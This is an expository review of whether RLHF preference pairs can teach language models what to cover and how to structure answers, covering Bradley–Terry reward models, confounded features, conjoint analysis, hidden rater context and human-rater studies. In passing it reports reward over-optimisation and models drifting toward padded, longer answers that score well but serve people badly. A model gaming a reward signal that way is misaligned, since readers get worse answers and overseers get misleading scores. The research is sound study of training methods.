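# Whether human preference judgments let AI models learn what to cover and how to arrange an answer

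## The argument and the terms it uses

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that people prefer. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose one. A second model learns to predict these choices, and developers use its predictions to train the first. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Developers of chat models still use it, alongside other methods, after initial training on large amounts of text.

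A rater who picks one answer over another does not have to give a reason. The rater may prefer an answer because it is more accurate, longer, friendlier or tidier, or because it responds to the question better, for instance by answering it in the first line instead of listing everything it could mean. Some researchers argue that the choice alone does not separate these reasons, so models cannot learn from it what to cover and how to arrange an answer. If they are right, collecting more of these choices will do little to improve a model's judgement about what to say.

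### How RLHF works

The procedure in Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) starts with a model that can already follow instructions and then runs as follows.

1. Developers give the model a prompt and sample two or more answers.
2. A rater compares two of the answers and marks one as chosen. The two answers and the label together form a preference pair.
3. Developers use many such pairs to fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score.
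4. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable.

The rater can be a person or an AI judge, which is a language model prompted to compare answers. According to *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a verbal mannerism in research papers, the open datasets UltraFeedback and Tülu 3 use AI judges, while HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 use people.

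The reward model in step 3 rests on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the Bradley–Terry model puts the probability that a rater chooses A at

P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5. If A leads by one point, its probability of being chosen is about 0.73, and a two-point lead raises that to about 0.88. Only the difference counts, so adding ten to both scores changes nothing. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting its scores until the formula assigns high probability to the choices raters made. In practice they minimise −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all the pairs.

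That expression does not include the reason for a choice, and the label does not record how strong the preference is. Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues (2025) give the example of a person who chooses apples over oranges and bananas over grapes. The two choices do not show which preference is stronger.

Step 4 needs a restraint, because the reward model only approximates human judgement. Training that pursues the score too hard ends in answers that score well and serve people badly, a failure that Lambert calls over-optimisation. Developers therefore charge the model for moving away from its starting point. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, write the objective as

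maximise E[r(y)] − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here E[r(y)] is the average score of the model's answers. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model π's probabilities for possible answers have moved from those of the starting model π_ref. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for this change. Direct preference optimisation, a common alternative, trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

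The argument concerns only what a chat model learns from preference pairs. Lambert places RLHF between two other kinds of training: fine-tuning on example answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics. A model could also learn what to cover and how to arrange an answer from either of these, or from pretraining.

### Six features of an answer

Suppose someone asks, "Is it all right to leave butter out overnight?" One answer gives a verdict and then the reason for it: "Yes, salted butter keeps well overnight in a covered dish. Butter holds little water, and the salt in that water slows the growth of bacteria." Another goes through different things the question could mean: "If you mean safety, salted butter keeps overnight. If you mean flavour, a covered dish slows rancidity. If you mean baking, soft butter creams easily."

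Both answers are true, written in plain prose, and twenty-five words long. A rater who prefers one therefore has little basis for the choice except how it responds to the question. The table defines the six features used in the argument and shows how the verdict answer might change in each.

| Feature | Meaning | A change to the verdict answer |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Whether the statements in an answer are true | Claim that butter never spoils |
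| Length | The number of words | Repeat the verdict at the end |
| Style | Wording and visual formatting, such as headings, lists and bold type | Put "Yes" in bold |
| Tone | The attitude an answer conveys, such as confidence, warmth or caution | Open with "Don't worry" |
| Coverage | Which points, and which readings of the question, an answer takes up or leaves out | Swap the point about bacteria for one about flavour |
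| Structure | The order of an answer's parts and the relations between them | Give the reason first and the verdict last |

Coverage and structure together make up an answer's rhetorical strategy.

Wider coverage is not always better. *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (Rosset, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) counts it as a virtue when an answer addresses the full scope of a question and all important perspectives. *No Questions are Stupid, but some are Poorly Posed* (Srikanth, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) found that people tend to settle on particular readings of poorly posed questions, while models try to address many readings at once. Someone standing in the kitchen with a butter dish probably wants a direct answer, while someone writing a page of kitchen advice may want a survey of views.

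Linguists have a more exact vocabulary for structure. *Align to Structure* (Kim, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) draws on rhetorical structure theory, which divides a text into short units, labels the relations between them (contrast or elaboration, for example) and separates main ideas from supporting detail. The second sentence of the verdict answer supports the first, whereas none of the survey's three sentences supports another.

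Headings and lists can affect both style and structure. A bulleted list is visual formatting, which is part of style, but cutting an explanation into bullets often removes the "because" that joined its parts, and that changes the structure too. Usage in the field also blurs the distinction. Lambert describes format as how an answer "is structured" and illustrates it with two replies to a question about sleeping better, the first a single sentence and the second a page with headings and lists. The second reply is also much longer and gives far more advice, so even this textbook example changes length and coverage along with format.

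In the butter answers, too, the change of structure slightly changes the tone, because an opening "Yes" sounds more confident than "If you mean". An appendix to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* makes the general point that style "is intertwined with what the information is". The six features are useful for analysis, but a writer cannot always change one without changing another.

A confounder is a feature that varies together with the one being studied, so its effect can be mistaken for that feature's effect. A matched pair is two answers written to differ in only one feature. The butter answers come close to being a matched pair for rhetorical strategy as a whole, but they differ in both coverage and structure, so a researcher could not tell which of these a rater liked.

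### The four premises

The argument against learning strategy from preferences runs like this:

1. A rater's choice between two answers depends on many features.
2. Those features vary together in the pairs that raters compare.
3. A reward model fitted to such pairs latches on to the features that are easiest to detect.
4. Training therefore changes those features and leaves coverage and structure unguided.

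The safest of these claims seems to be that choices have many causes. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course that accompanies his book, says that a reward model compresses many things into one number, including helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length, taste, the rater's culture and the interface on the screen. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) compared chosen with rejected answers and found that length, sentiment and politeness each had only a limited influence, which points to a combination of causes. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a public French government site where people vote between two models' answers, cautions, without measuring either effect, that longer, more confident or emoji-rich answers may win even when the information is of similar quality, and that some users may not read both answers carefully before voting.

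There is firmer quantitative evidence that features vary together, at least for length. *JudgmentBench* (2026) used answers generated at three intended levels of quality for 30 tasks. The excellent answers were typically about twice as long as the intermediate ones, and in 99.3% of the comparisons the longer answer was also the better one. A model trained to pick the better answer from such pairs could be right almost every time by choosing the longer one.

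The human raters in that study, however, picked the better answer only 66.9% of the time. Always choosing the longer answer would have raised that to 99.3%. Length and quality were therefore nearly inseparable in the answers, but something other than length influenced the raters.

Entanglement also appears in ordinary votes. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of about 137,000 votes from the French site, found that winning is associated with an answer's formatting, length and language, and that many of these associations overlap. That leaves open whether voters are swayed by presentation or good presentation accompanies good content.

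Rosset and colleagues point to a separate weakness in the data, which is that the two answers in a pair often come from the same model. Two such answers may well share a strategy. If both survey every reading of the butter question, the rater's choice between them gives no information about whether surveying was a good idea.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, by Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, reports that models standing in for human judgement, such as reward models, rely too heavily on features like length, structure and style, at the expense of substance. The butter example suggests why. A difference in length is visible in the answers themselves, but to judge coverage, a reward model has to identify what the question could mean and which meaning the asker probably had in mind.

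The finding fits the argument if "structure" in their list means lists and headings. It fits less well if the word means the order of ideas, because reward models would then be responding to part of an answer's rhetorical strategy, even if badly.

The last premise needs the most careful wording. Its first half has support. Preference training makes answers longer, and *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* credits Singhal and colleagues with showing in 2024 that length accounts for much of the measured gain. But "unguided" cannot mean that structure stays the same, because Slocum and colleagues note that RLHF and direct preference optimisation make the structure of responses more repetitive, an effect that does not appear in models fine-tuned only on example answers. Whether preference training moves structure towards what suits the question remains an open question.

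Rewarding length can also change what a model covers. The easiest way to lengthen the verdict on butter is to add something about flavour and baking, so a reward for length could push a model towards the survey even if no rater wanted one. The training signal would then guide coverage after all, though by accident and perhaps in the wrong direction.

### The strong and the weak conclusion

This argument is used to support two conclusions. The strong conclusion is that models cannot learn rhetorical strategy from preference pairs. The weak conclusion is that they can learn it but need many more pairs, or better-chosen ones, than they would if the labels separated the features.

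The premises support the weak conclusion better than the strong one. Features can vary together more or less closely, and most collections will contain some pairs that break the pattern. Whenever a rater prefers a short answer with a good strategy to a long answer with a poor one, that choice supplies some of the missing information. The strong conclusion holds only if such pairs are absent or reward models learn nothing from them, however many there are. A single clear case of a model learning strategy from ordinary preference pairs would refute it. Testing the weak conclusion requires comparing, at equal cost, ordinary pairs with a signal that separates the features.

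Most of the researchers whose work the argument draws on don't reach its strong conclusion. Rosset and colleagues come closest to its starting point. They object that most reward models learn a single score from raters "without clear knowledge of why they made that decision", and they call the results naive preference models. But they propose keeping preference pairs and building them differently, so that the preference in each pair is based on a known principle. That only makes sense if models can learn such principles from pairs.

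In *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025) call binary judgements an opaque and coarse-grained guide to what makes one model-written explanation better than another. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* also questions which properties a single preference score captures. It found that the scores reflected a range of error types fairly well but under-represented factuality. A single score can evidently carry information about several properties at once, though unevenly.

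Kim and colleagues criticize the goal of most alignment work rather than its data. They write that this work focuses on "what humans prefer, rather than how humans structure" a coherent text, and they propose rewarding structure directly. Their criticism leaves open whether preference pairs could teach a model structure if developers used them for that purpose.

*DiscoTrace* (Srikanth, Boyd-Graber and Rudinger, 2026) deals most directly with rhetorical strategy but offers the least explanation of causes. It compares answers from nine human communities with those of language models. The abstract reports that the models lack the communities' rhetorical diversity and systematically favour breadth, but it does not mention preference pairs, reward models or RLHF. The models' pattern is what one might expect if preference training left strategy unguided, but it would look the same if the habit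 came from example answers or from the models' original training text.

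## What a choice between two answers can reveal in theory

A single choice reveals almost nothing about a rater's reasons, but thousands of choices can reveal a good deal, because those reasons affect which kinds of answer win and how often. The answers that raters compare determine whether these results can distinguish one reason from another.

### Recovering the weight of each feature

Suppose a rater scores an answer on two features: the number of relevant points it covers, c, and its length in hundreds of words, l. The score is a weighted sum:

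r = w_c · c + w_l · l.

With this score, the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

P(A chosen over B) = σ(w_c · Δc + w_l · Δl),

where Δc and Δl are A's lead over B in points and in length. This is logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, with feature differences as its inputs. Given enough pairs, it recovers both weights, provided the two differences vary independently.

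If the true weights are 1.0 for each extra point and 0.2 for each extra 100 words, A wins 73% of the time when it covers one more point at equal length, and 55% of the time when it covers the same points in 100 more words. The inverse of σ, ln(p / (1 − p)), turns a win rate p back into a score difference. This gives 1.0 for the first kind of pair and 0.2 for the second, which recovers both weights without asking the raters why they chose.

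Market researchers have used this idea since the early 1970s under the name conjoint analysis. They show people hypothetical products that differ in several attributes, ask which one they prefer, and work out how much each attribute counts. In *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto adapted the method for political science because ordinary survey experiments had much the same problem as preference pairs. One prominent study varied an immigrant's ethnicity in a news story by changing his face, name and country of origin. Readers could also have inferred differences in education, language or religion, so the researchers could not tell which of these mattered. Hainmueller and colleagues call such attributes "aliased". They addressed this by randomising each attribute separately, while keeping the forced choice between two options.

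*Conjoint Survey Experiments* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2019) gives a later example. Each of 503 people made 15 choices between two imaginary candidates for the US Democratic nomination, who differed in ten attributes. Those attributes allow 233,280 different candidates, but the 15,090 profiles generated in the experiment were enough to estimate the average effect of each attribute. For instance, describing a candidate as straight rather than gay raised the chance of winning a comparison by about 4 percentage points. The simplest way to estimate this effect is to subtract the share of gay candidates that respondents chose from the share of straight candidates they chose. The other attributes vary at random, so they balance out, and the calculation doesn't need the Bradley–Terry formula.

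Choices between chat answers are harder to interpret than choices in a conjoint study. A conjoint table labels its attributes, but a rater has to notice what a page of prose covers. Bansak and colleagues cite a validation study in which the same attributes had weaker effects, though in the same direction, when they appeared in a paragraph instead of a table, apparently because respondents engaged less with the text. A more serious difference is that conjoint researchers draw the attributes at random, while nobody randomizes the coverage and length of answers sampled from a language model.

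### When two features always move together

If each extra point comes with exactly 100 more words, Δc and Δl are equal in every pair, and the formula reduces to σ((w_c + w_l) · Δc). The data can then determine the sum of the weights, but not either weight alone. The sum is 1.2, so an answer with one more point wins 77% of the time. More pairs of the same kind would only make the estimate of that sum more precise.

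The table compares the true win rates with the predictions of three models that divide the 1.2 differently.

| How A differs from B | True win rate for A | All credit to length | All credit to coverage | Credit split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more point, 100 more words | 77% | 77% | 77% | 77% |
| One more point, same length | 73% | 50% | 77% | 65% |
| Same points, 100 more words | 55% | 77% | 50% | 65% |
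| One more point, 100 fewer words | 69% | 23% | 77% | 50% |

Only the first row occurs in the training data, and all three models fit it perfectly. The model that scores answers by length alone gives padding as much credit as relevant points. Its worst error is in the last row, where it predicts that the fuller, shorter answer will lose three times out of four. A chat model trained on its scores would score 1.2 higher for every 100 words it added, regardless of their content.

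The pairs fit these models equally well, so the fitting procedure determines which one results. In the simplest case, a weighted-sum model that starts with all weights at zero and adjusts them by gradient descent ends with exactly the smallest weights that fit, measured by the sum of their squares. If both features enter on the same scale, each gets half the credit. If length enters at three times the scale of coverage, it gets nine-tenths of the credit, or 1.08 out of 1.2. Large reward models are far more complicated, but this suggests a plausible mechanism for the argument's third premise, in which a feature that the model represents strongly can take the credit due to one that it represents weakly.

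If a feature never differs between the two answers in a pair, its weight drops out of the formula. This is part of why Rosset and colleagues worry about pairs sampled from a single model. The same problem would also affect datasets whose answers differ mostly in style, tone and refusal.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, place these failures in a general account of cause and effect. They list assumptions that together allow a reward model to predict how raters would choose between answers it has not seen:

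- The recorded choice is the one the rater would make when shown that pair.
- No unrecorded trait of the rater affects both which pairs the rater sees and which answers the rater prefers.
- A limited set of features captures everything about the prompt and the answers that affects the score.
- Every combination of those features has some chance of appearing.

Two qualities that always vary together violate the last condition, which they call latent positivity. In one of their examples, which is close to the worked one, complete answers usually need elaboration, so answers that are both complete and succinct are rare. They also note that the assumptions are sufficient but not necessary, so a model may still learn the right weights when one of them fails, especially if it has data from several settings.

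### How much separation is enough

Few features are perfectly correlated. If two features have a correlation of ρ across answer pairs, the variance of each estimated weight grows by a factor of roughly 1 / (1 − ρ²), and so does the number of pairs needed for a given precision. Compared with uncorrelated features, a correlation of 0.63 requires about 1.7 times as many pairs, 0.9 about five times as many, and 0.99 about fifty times as many.

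In *JudgmentBench*, an extreme case, the longer answer was better in 99.3% of comparisons. If "longer" and "better" each count as +1 or −1, their correlation is 0.986, which multiplies the number of comparisons required by about 36. Only the seven comparisons in a thousand where the longer answer was not better could help separate the effect of length from the effect of quality.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured how correlation between two qualities affects reward models. They took scores for truthfulness and instruction-following from the dataset UltraFeedback and labelled pairs by a formula that gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and instruction-following three quarters. They then trained reward models on sets of pairs with different correlations between the two scores. As the correlation in training rose from zero to 0.9, accuracy fell only from 69.3% to 67.6% on new pairs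 with the same correlation, but from 64.5% to 57.8% on pairs where the correlation was negative. Guessing would give 50%. An ordinary held-out test would therefore have missed most of the loss of accuracy. The two scores have a correlation of 0.63 in UltraFeedback as a whole, so the problem is not limited to artificially extreme correlations.

The features could still vary separately, so unlimited data would have let the models tell them apart. The paper draws the weaker conclusion, that the loss is a statistical problem and not a fundamental failure of identification.

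In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) treat preference pairs as encoding the probability that one answer beats another for a given prompt, without assuming that raters have scores in their heads. They prove that if those probabilities fit the Bradley–Terry formula and the reward model is flexible enough to express them, training on unlimited data recovers them exactly. The guarantee covers only the kinds of pair that occur in the data, which in the worked example means the first row of the table.

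If the probabilities do not fit the formula, training finds the closest probabilities that do. Closeness here means a low Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over pairs according to how often they appear. Rare pairs therefore have little effect on the result, and pairs in which one answer covers more and the other is shorter may well be rare.

They also show that the formula always fits if, for each prompt, the chosen and rejected answers are drawn independently, one from a pool of good answers and the other from a pool of bad ones. Pairs made by editing the rejected answer into the chosen one can violate this condition. Editing is the obvious way to make matched pairs, but the problem matters most when the editor also decides which version is better. If raters choose between the two versions and their choices follow the formula, it holds however the pair was made.

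Pukdee and colleagues prove that two quantities, margin and connectivity, govern how well a reward model learns from limited data. The margin is the gap between the true scores of two answers. The wider it is, the larger the estimation error can be without changing their ranking. Connectivity measures how well the compared pairs cover the differences that will matter when the model is in use. For a weighted-sum score, it depends on how much the feature differences vary in the direction where they vary least. (Formally, it is the smallest eigenvalue of their covariance matrix, rescaled by the spread of the features in the test data.) In the worked example, that direction is a trade of points for words. For two features with equal spread that are independent in the test data, connectivity is proportional to 1 − ρ. The proven limit on the error grows as connectivity shrinks.

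To test this on real data, they trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them on the same UltraFeedback pairs, relabelled by a separate reward model. Accuracy ranged from 74.0% for HH-RLHF to 82.2% for UltraFeedback's own training pairs. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which focus on safety, had fairly large margins but low connectivity to the test pairs. SHP had smaller margins but the highest connectivity, and came second at 78.4%. For the same number of training pairs, the choice of pairs changed accuracy by about eight points.

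Trying to make pairs more clear-cut can backfire. Developers often sample N answers and pair the best with the worst or a random one. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) reports that a larger N widens the margins but lowers connectivity, because intermediate answers drop out of the comparisons. The paper recommends a large N when labels are scarce and a smaller one when they are plentiful.

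### Small effects

Suppose a researcher has pairs that differ in one feature alone and wants to know whether it shifts the win rate away from 50%. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the number of comparisons needed is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / d² ≈ 1.96 / d²,

where d is the shift in the win rate. A shift of 20 percentage points takes about 50 comparisons and a shift of 2 points takes about 4,900. Dividing the effect by ten multiplies the work by a hundred.

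This arithmetic gives no reason to think rhetorical strategy is especially hard to learn from comparisons. In the worked example, an extra point shifts the win rate by 23 percentage points, which a researcher could detect in about 37 comparisons. An extra 100 words shifts it by 5 percentage points, which would take about 790. Even if the correlation seen in *JudgmentBench* multiplied the 37 by 36, the total would be about 1,300, and the French voting site alone has supplied about 137,000 votes for analysis. If strategy affects raters' choices by a similar amount, the quantity of data is not the obstacle to learning its average effect. If its effect is closer to 2 percentage points, quantity could matter a great deal. Which effect size is more realistic cannot be determined from the theory.

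### Effects that change with the question

The average effect of breadth may be the wrong thing to learn, because breadth can help on some questions and hurt on others. We have assumed so far that an extra point always improves an answer, but someone asking whether the butter is still safe may want only one point. Suppose extra breadth adds 1.0 to the score on half of all questions and subtracts 1.0 on the other half. The broader answer wins 73% of the time on the first half and 27% on the second. Across all questions it wins 50% of the time, so a model with a single weight for breadth learns a weight of zero, as if raters didn't care about it.

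Kobalczyk and van der Schaar make the same point about conciseness. The best level of conciseness differs between summarising and creative writing, so the type of task changes how conciseness affects the score. If the type of task only added an amount to the score, that amount would cancel out when two answers are compared, because both respond to the same prompt.

The remedy is to let the weight depend on the question. In a regression, this means multiplying breadth by an indicator of question type, which would recover the +1.0 and the −1.0 separately. Reward models can do something similar under the Bradley–Terry formula, because they already read the prompt along with the answer. But they need enough examples of each type. At 37 comparisons per type, two types need 74 and a thousand types need 37,000, unless the model can apply what it learns from one type to another. Coverage and structure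 probably require more comparisons than length or formatting, because a rater who likes bold headings may like them almost everywhere, while the right points to cover change with every question.

### Raters who want different things

Sometimes the prompt does not show what type of question it is. The person in the kitchen and the advice writer can ask about butter in identical words. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, the purpose behind a question or the instructions the rater followed.

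A reward model trained on people's choices between two answers provably ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by how often it beats the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give any answer any score.

In a hypothetical case, raters rank three answers: the verdict on butter, the survey of readings, and an essay on the history of dairy storage. Sixty per cent rank the verdict first, the survey second and the essay last. The other 40 per cent rank the survey first, the essay second and the verdict last.

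| Answer | Against the verdict | Against the survey | Against the essay | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Survey | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Essay | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The survey gets the highest score because it has the highest average, although 60% of raters would choose the verdict over it. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these figures predicts that the survey beats the verdict 58% of the time, when the true figure is 40%. If the developers drop the essay, which nobody ranks first, the verdict gets the highest score again. The learned preference between two strategies therefore depends on which other strategies were included.

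Conjoint analysis has a similar problem. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, showed that the average effect of an attribute can point in the opposite direction from the majority's preference. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2023) defend the average as a meaningful summary of both the direction and strength of people's preferences, and they too describe it as a generalised Borda rule.

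The main example in Siththaranjan and colleagues' paper is about coverage. A company trains an assistant for college applicants on its customers' choices, and most customers come from high-income families. These customers mildly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, while a minority badly need the information. Each choice counts the same however much is at stake, so the assistant learns to omit the grant, even though including it would do more good overall.

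No refinement of the training method fully solves this. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover which answer has the greater average benefit from comparisons alone, even if the comparisons are unlimited. Of the theoretical results, this comes closest to the strong conclusion, but the entanglement it concerns is between the needs of different people, which comparisons would mix even if length, tone and style were identical in every pair. However, if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, the learned order agrees with the average benefit under mild conditions. The two can differ when people's needs favour different answers, as in the butter and Pell Grant examples.

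Developers can also look for signs of hidden context. In the HH-RLHF dataset, raters judged some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each answer a spread of scores instead of a single number. In one version, the text accounted for 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness pairs and 77% on the harmlessness pairs, but only 53% on the two combined. The drop indicates that something outside the text affected the choices, but developers can't tell from it what that was.

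Hidden context does further harm when it also influences the prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics and also like detailed, technical answers. A reward model could learn to prefer jargon in answers to niche questions, whoever asks them. To simulate this kind of confounding, they used a version of HH-RLHF with labels added so that each pair was judged for both helpfulness and harmlessness. They gave the reward models the rater's objective as an input. When each objective appeared in training with only one kind of prompt, all three model designs scored below 55% on the opposite combinations. Accuracy rose as the training data mixed objectives and prompts more freely. The same confounding can arise when people write their own prompts and then vote on the answers.

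### Choosing from more than two answers

One choice between two answers carries so little information that developers may want to let raters choose from a longer list. This is risky with the standard formula because, when extended to several answers, it assumes the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under that assumption, the ratio between the chances of choosing any two options stays the same whatever other options are available.

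*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the flaw with guesses at a person's favourite pet. People offered "dog" and "cat" choose each half the time. Adding "feline" should take choices only from "cat" and leave "dog" at one half, but the formula gives each of the three answers one third.

They then tested the assumption using the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 supplied concise answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the raters, choosing an informative answer about 70% of the time. A reward model trained on pairs learned this preference correctly. Another, trained on lists of one concise answer and three informative ones, favoured the concise answers. The three informative answers split 70% of the choices, or about 23% each, while the concise answer got 30%. The formula assumes the four answers are unrelated, so it gives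 the concise one the highest score. Surveys could look unpopular in the same way if a list contained several near-identical ones and one verdict.

Xu and colleagues find that when raters compare pairs of answers, the assumption does little harm in the usual method of training a reward model and then optimising against it. Two less common methods, inclusive learning and sequence likelihood calibration from human feedback, go wrong even with pairs. Both favour ideas that can be worded in many ways, and long answers have far more possible wordings than short ones. In their example, 60% of people prefer an idea that takes ten words and 40% prefer one that takes a thousand, yet the trained model tends to produce the longer one. A model can therefore become wordier even if no rater wanted more words, so an increase in length after training is not by itself evidence of what raters like.

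### Which premises the theory supports

The first premise, that a choice depends on many features, does little to support the argument's conclusion. Respondents in a conjoint experiment weigh ten attributes at once and give no reasons, yet researchers can still estimate the average effect of each attribute. The argument therefore depends on the second premise, which concerns how the answers in a pair differ.

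In theory, preference judgments can't separate the effects of coverage and structure if the two always vary together. If their correlation is 0.9, separating them takes about five times as many judgments as it would if they were uncorrelated. Researchers would have to measure how strongly the two are correlated in real preference data and how much they affect raters. Developers can also make the effects easier to separate by building pairs of answers that break the correlation or by asking raters about one feature at a time.

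The third premise has conditional support. When the pairs don't establish which feature made one answer preferable, the reward model's design determines which feature gets the credit, and that feature could plausibly be length. Scoring answers of equal length that differ in coverage would show whether this happens in practice, since a model that credits only length must score them the same.

Theory does not generally support the claim that training leaves coverage and structure unguided. A reward model that has learned to take the prompt into account could guide both well, while one that rewards length would guide coverage towards padding. We can only find out which happens by studying trained models. The asker's unrecorded needs are the only obstacle that better-built pairs would not remove, and they are not limited to preference pairs. For instance, someone writing a sample answer to the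 butter question also wouldn't know whether the asker was standing in the kitchen.

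## Studies of human raters

Theory does not establish how strongly each feature of an answer affects a rater's choice. Researchers have studied this by altering answers and comparing the ratings, and by asking raters for their reasons. The experiments have focused on accuracy, length and tone. Most of the evidence on coverage and structure comes from raters' written reasons, which are harder to interpret than the experimental results.

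### Errors in confident answers

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2024), by Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo, reports two experiments with crowdworkers. The answers they rated came from 2023 models, so the error rates are out of date, but the raters' behaviour is still relevant.

For the first experiment, the researchers collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. Four language models had written most of them, and the rest came from the original datasets. One group of crowdworkers scored each text from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group marked which of ten types of error each text contained. The researchers then ran a regression to estimate how much each type of error lowers the overall score.

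Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the prompt lowered it by much less. Four types of error, including harmful content and bad grammar, had no measurable effect, perhaps because they occurred in less than 1% of the texts.

The small weight for factuality could mean that raters cared little about false statements or that they didn't notice them. The regression can't distinguish these explanations, because the error labels also came from crowdworkers. The list of errors left out most of what matters for rhetorical strategy. Raters could mark an answer for straying off topic, but not for omitting an important point or putting its points in an unhelpful order.

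To check that raters were paying attention, the researchers included some answers written for a different prompt. Raters scored these below the genuine answer more than 97% of the time. The crowdworkers who were looking for errors correctly marked them as irrelevant, but also marked them as less factual, even though the instructions asked them to judge factuality regardless of the prompt. A bad overall impression seems to have affected their judgement of a separate feature, which psychologists call a halo effect.

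In the second experiment, hidden instructions made the models write in a cautious or authoritative tone, or in simple or complex language. Crowdworkers rated 1,500 of these answers, and the three researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error. The table gives the share of answers in which each group found a factual error.

| Tone the model had to adopt | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
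| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the tone became more confident, the researchers found more errors and the crowdworkers found fewer. Crowdworkers reported factual errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious answers, but at less than a tenth of it in authoritative ones. Whether the language was simple or complex made no significant difference to how often crowdworkers reported them.

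However, the instructions changed much more than tone. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer factual claims, which probably explains why they contained fewer errors. More of them were also refusals (24%, up from 3.5%), which the researchers left out of their main comparison. When one model had to sound unsure about making sloe gin, it explained how to make ordinary gin instead, so a rater who disliked that answer may have been reacting to something other than its tone.

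This makes the paper's best-known figure harder to interpret, a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive an answer seemed and how good raters thought it was (for complexity of language, it was 0.53). Raters may reward confidence, or answers that contain what the reader wanted may also tend to sound confident. The researchers leave the direction of causation open.

The researchers also compared Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, with Command 52B from Cohere, where two of the three researchers worked. At the same quality score, Llama 2's answers sounded more assertive. This might mean that RLHF had increased assertiveness faster than quality. But the models differ in size and developer, and Command had also been fine-tuned on preference scores. Any of these factors could explain the gap. The researchers call the result preliminary and suggest repeating the comparison with equivalent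 base models.

### Answers with deliberate flaws

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) controlled more closely how the answers differed. For each of 40 general questions, they had GPT-4 write a correct answer, three answers with increasingly serious factual errors, one with spelling mistakes and one with bad grammar. Each of the six had a version of about 100 words and one of about 50, and the researchers edited any that did not fit its description. The 377 crowdworkers in the study compared the answers in pairs. Twenty people the researchers call experts, each with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged a sample of 200 pairs.

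The results are Elo ratings, which come from chess and use the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale. A 100-point lead means an expected score of 64%, counting a tie as half a win.

| Answer | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Bad grammar, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |
| Several major factual errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
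| Several major factual errors, 50 words | 937 | 832 |

The crowdworkers rated long answers with major errors above short correct ones. They scored a correct answer 121 points lower when its length was halved, but a long answer only 66 points lower when it contained major errors. The experts penalized errors more than brevity, taking off 270 points for major errors and 133 for halving the length. Some of the errors were obvious. For example, one answer about coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

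An answer of 100 words has room for more advice than one of 50, so coverage probably changed along with length, and a preference for the longer answer doesn't show that raters like padding. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* has the same ambiguity, since its raters preferred longer answers until repetition set in.

A gap of 121 points implies that crowdworkers would favour the longer correct answer about 67% of the time. About 70 comparisons would be enough to detect this shift of 17 percentage points from an even split. The gap reflects both length and coverage, so the effect of coverage alone could be much smaller, but the experiment gives no reason to think that it is negligible.

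Wu and Aji also asked raters to judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, but this did not fully separate the features. On accuracy, crowdworkers rated error-free 100-word answers 93 points higher than error-free 50-word ones, and experts rated them 140 points higher. Raters may have treated an omission as an inaccuracy, or the longer answers may have made a better general impression. Training trials are needed to find out whether separate ratings are still useful to a model.

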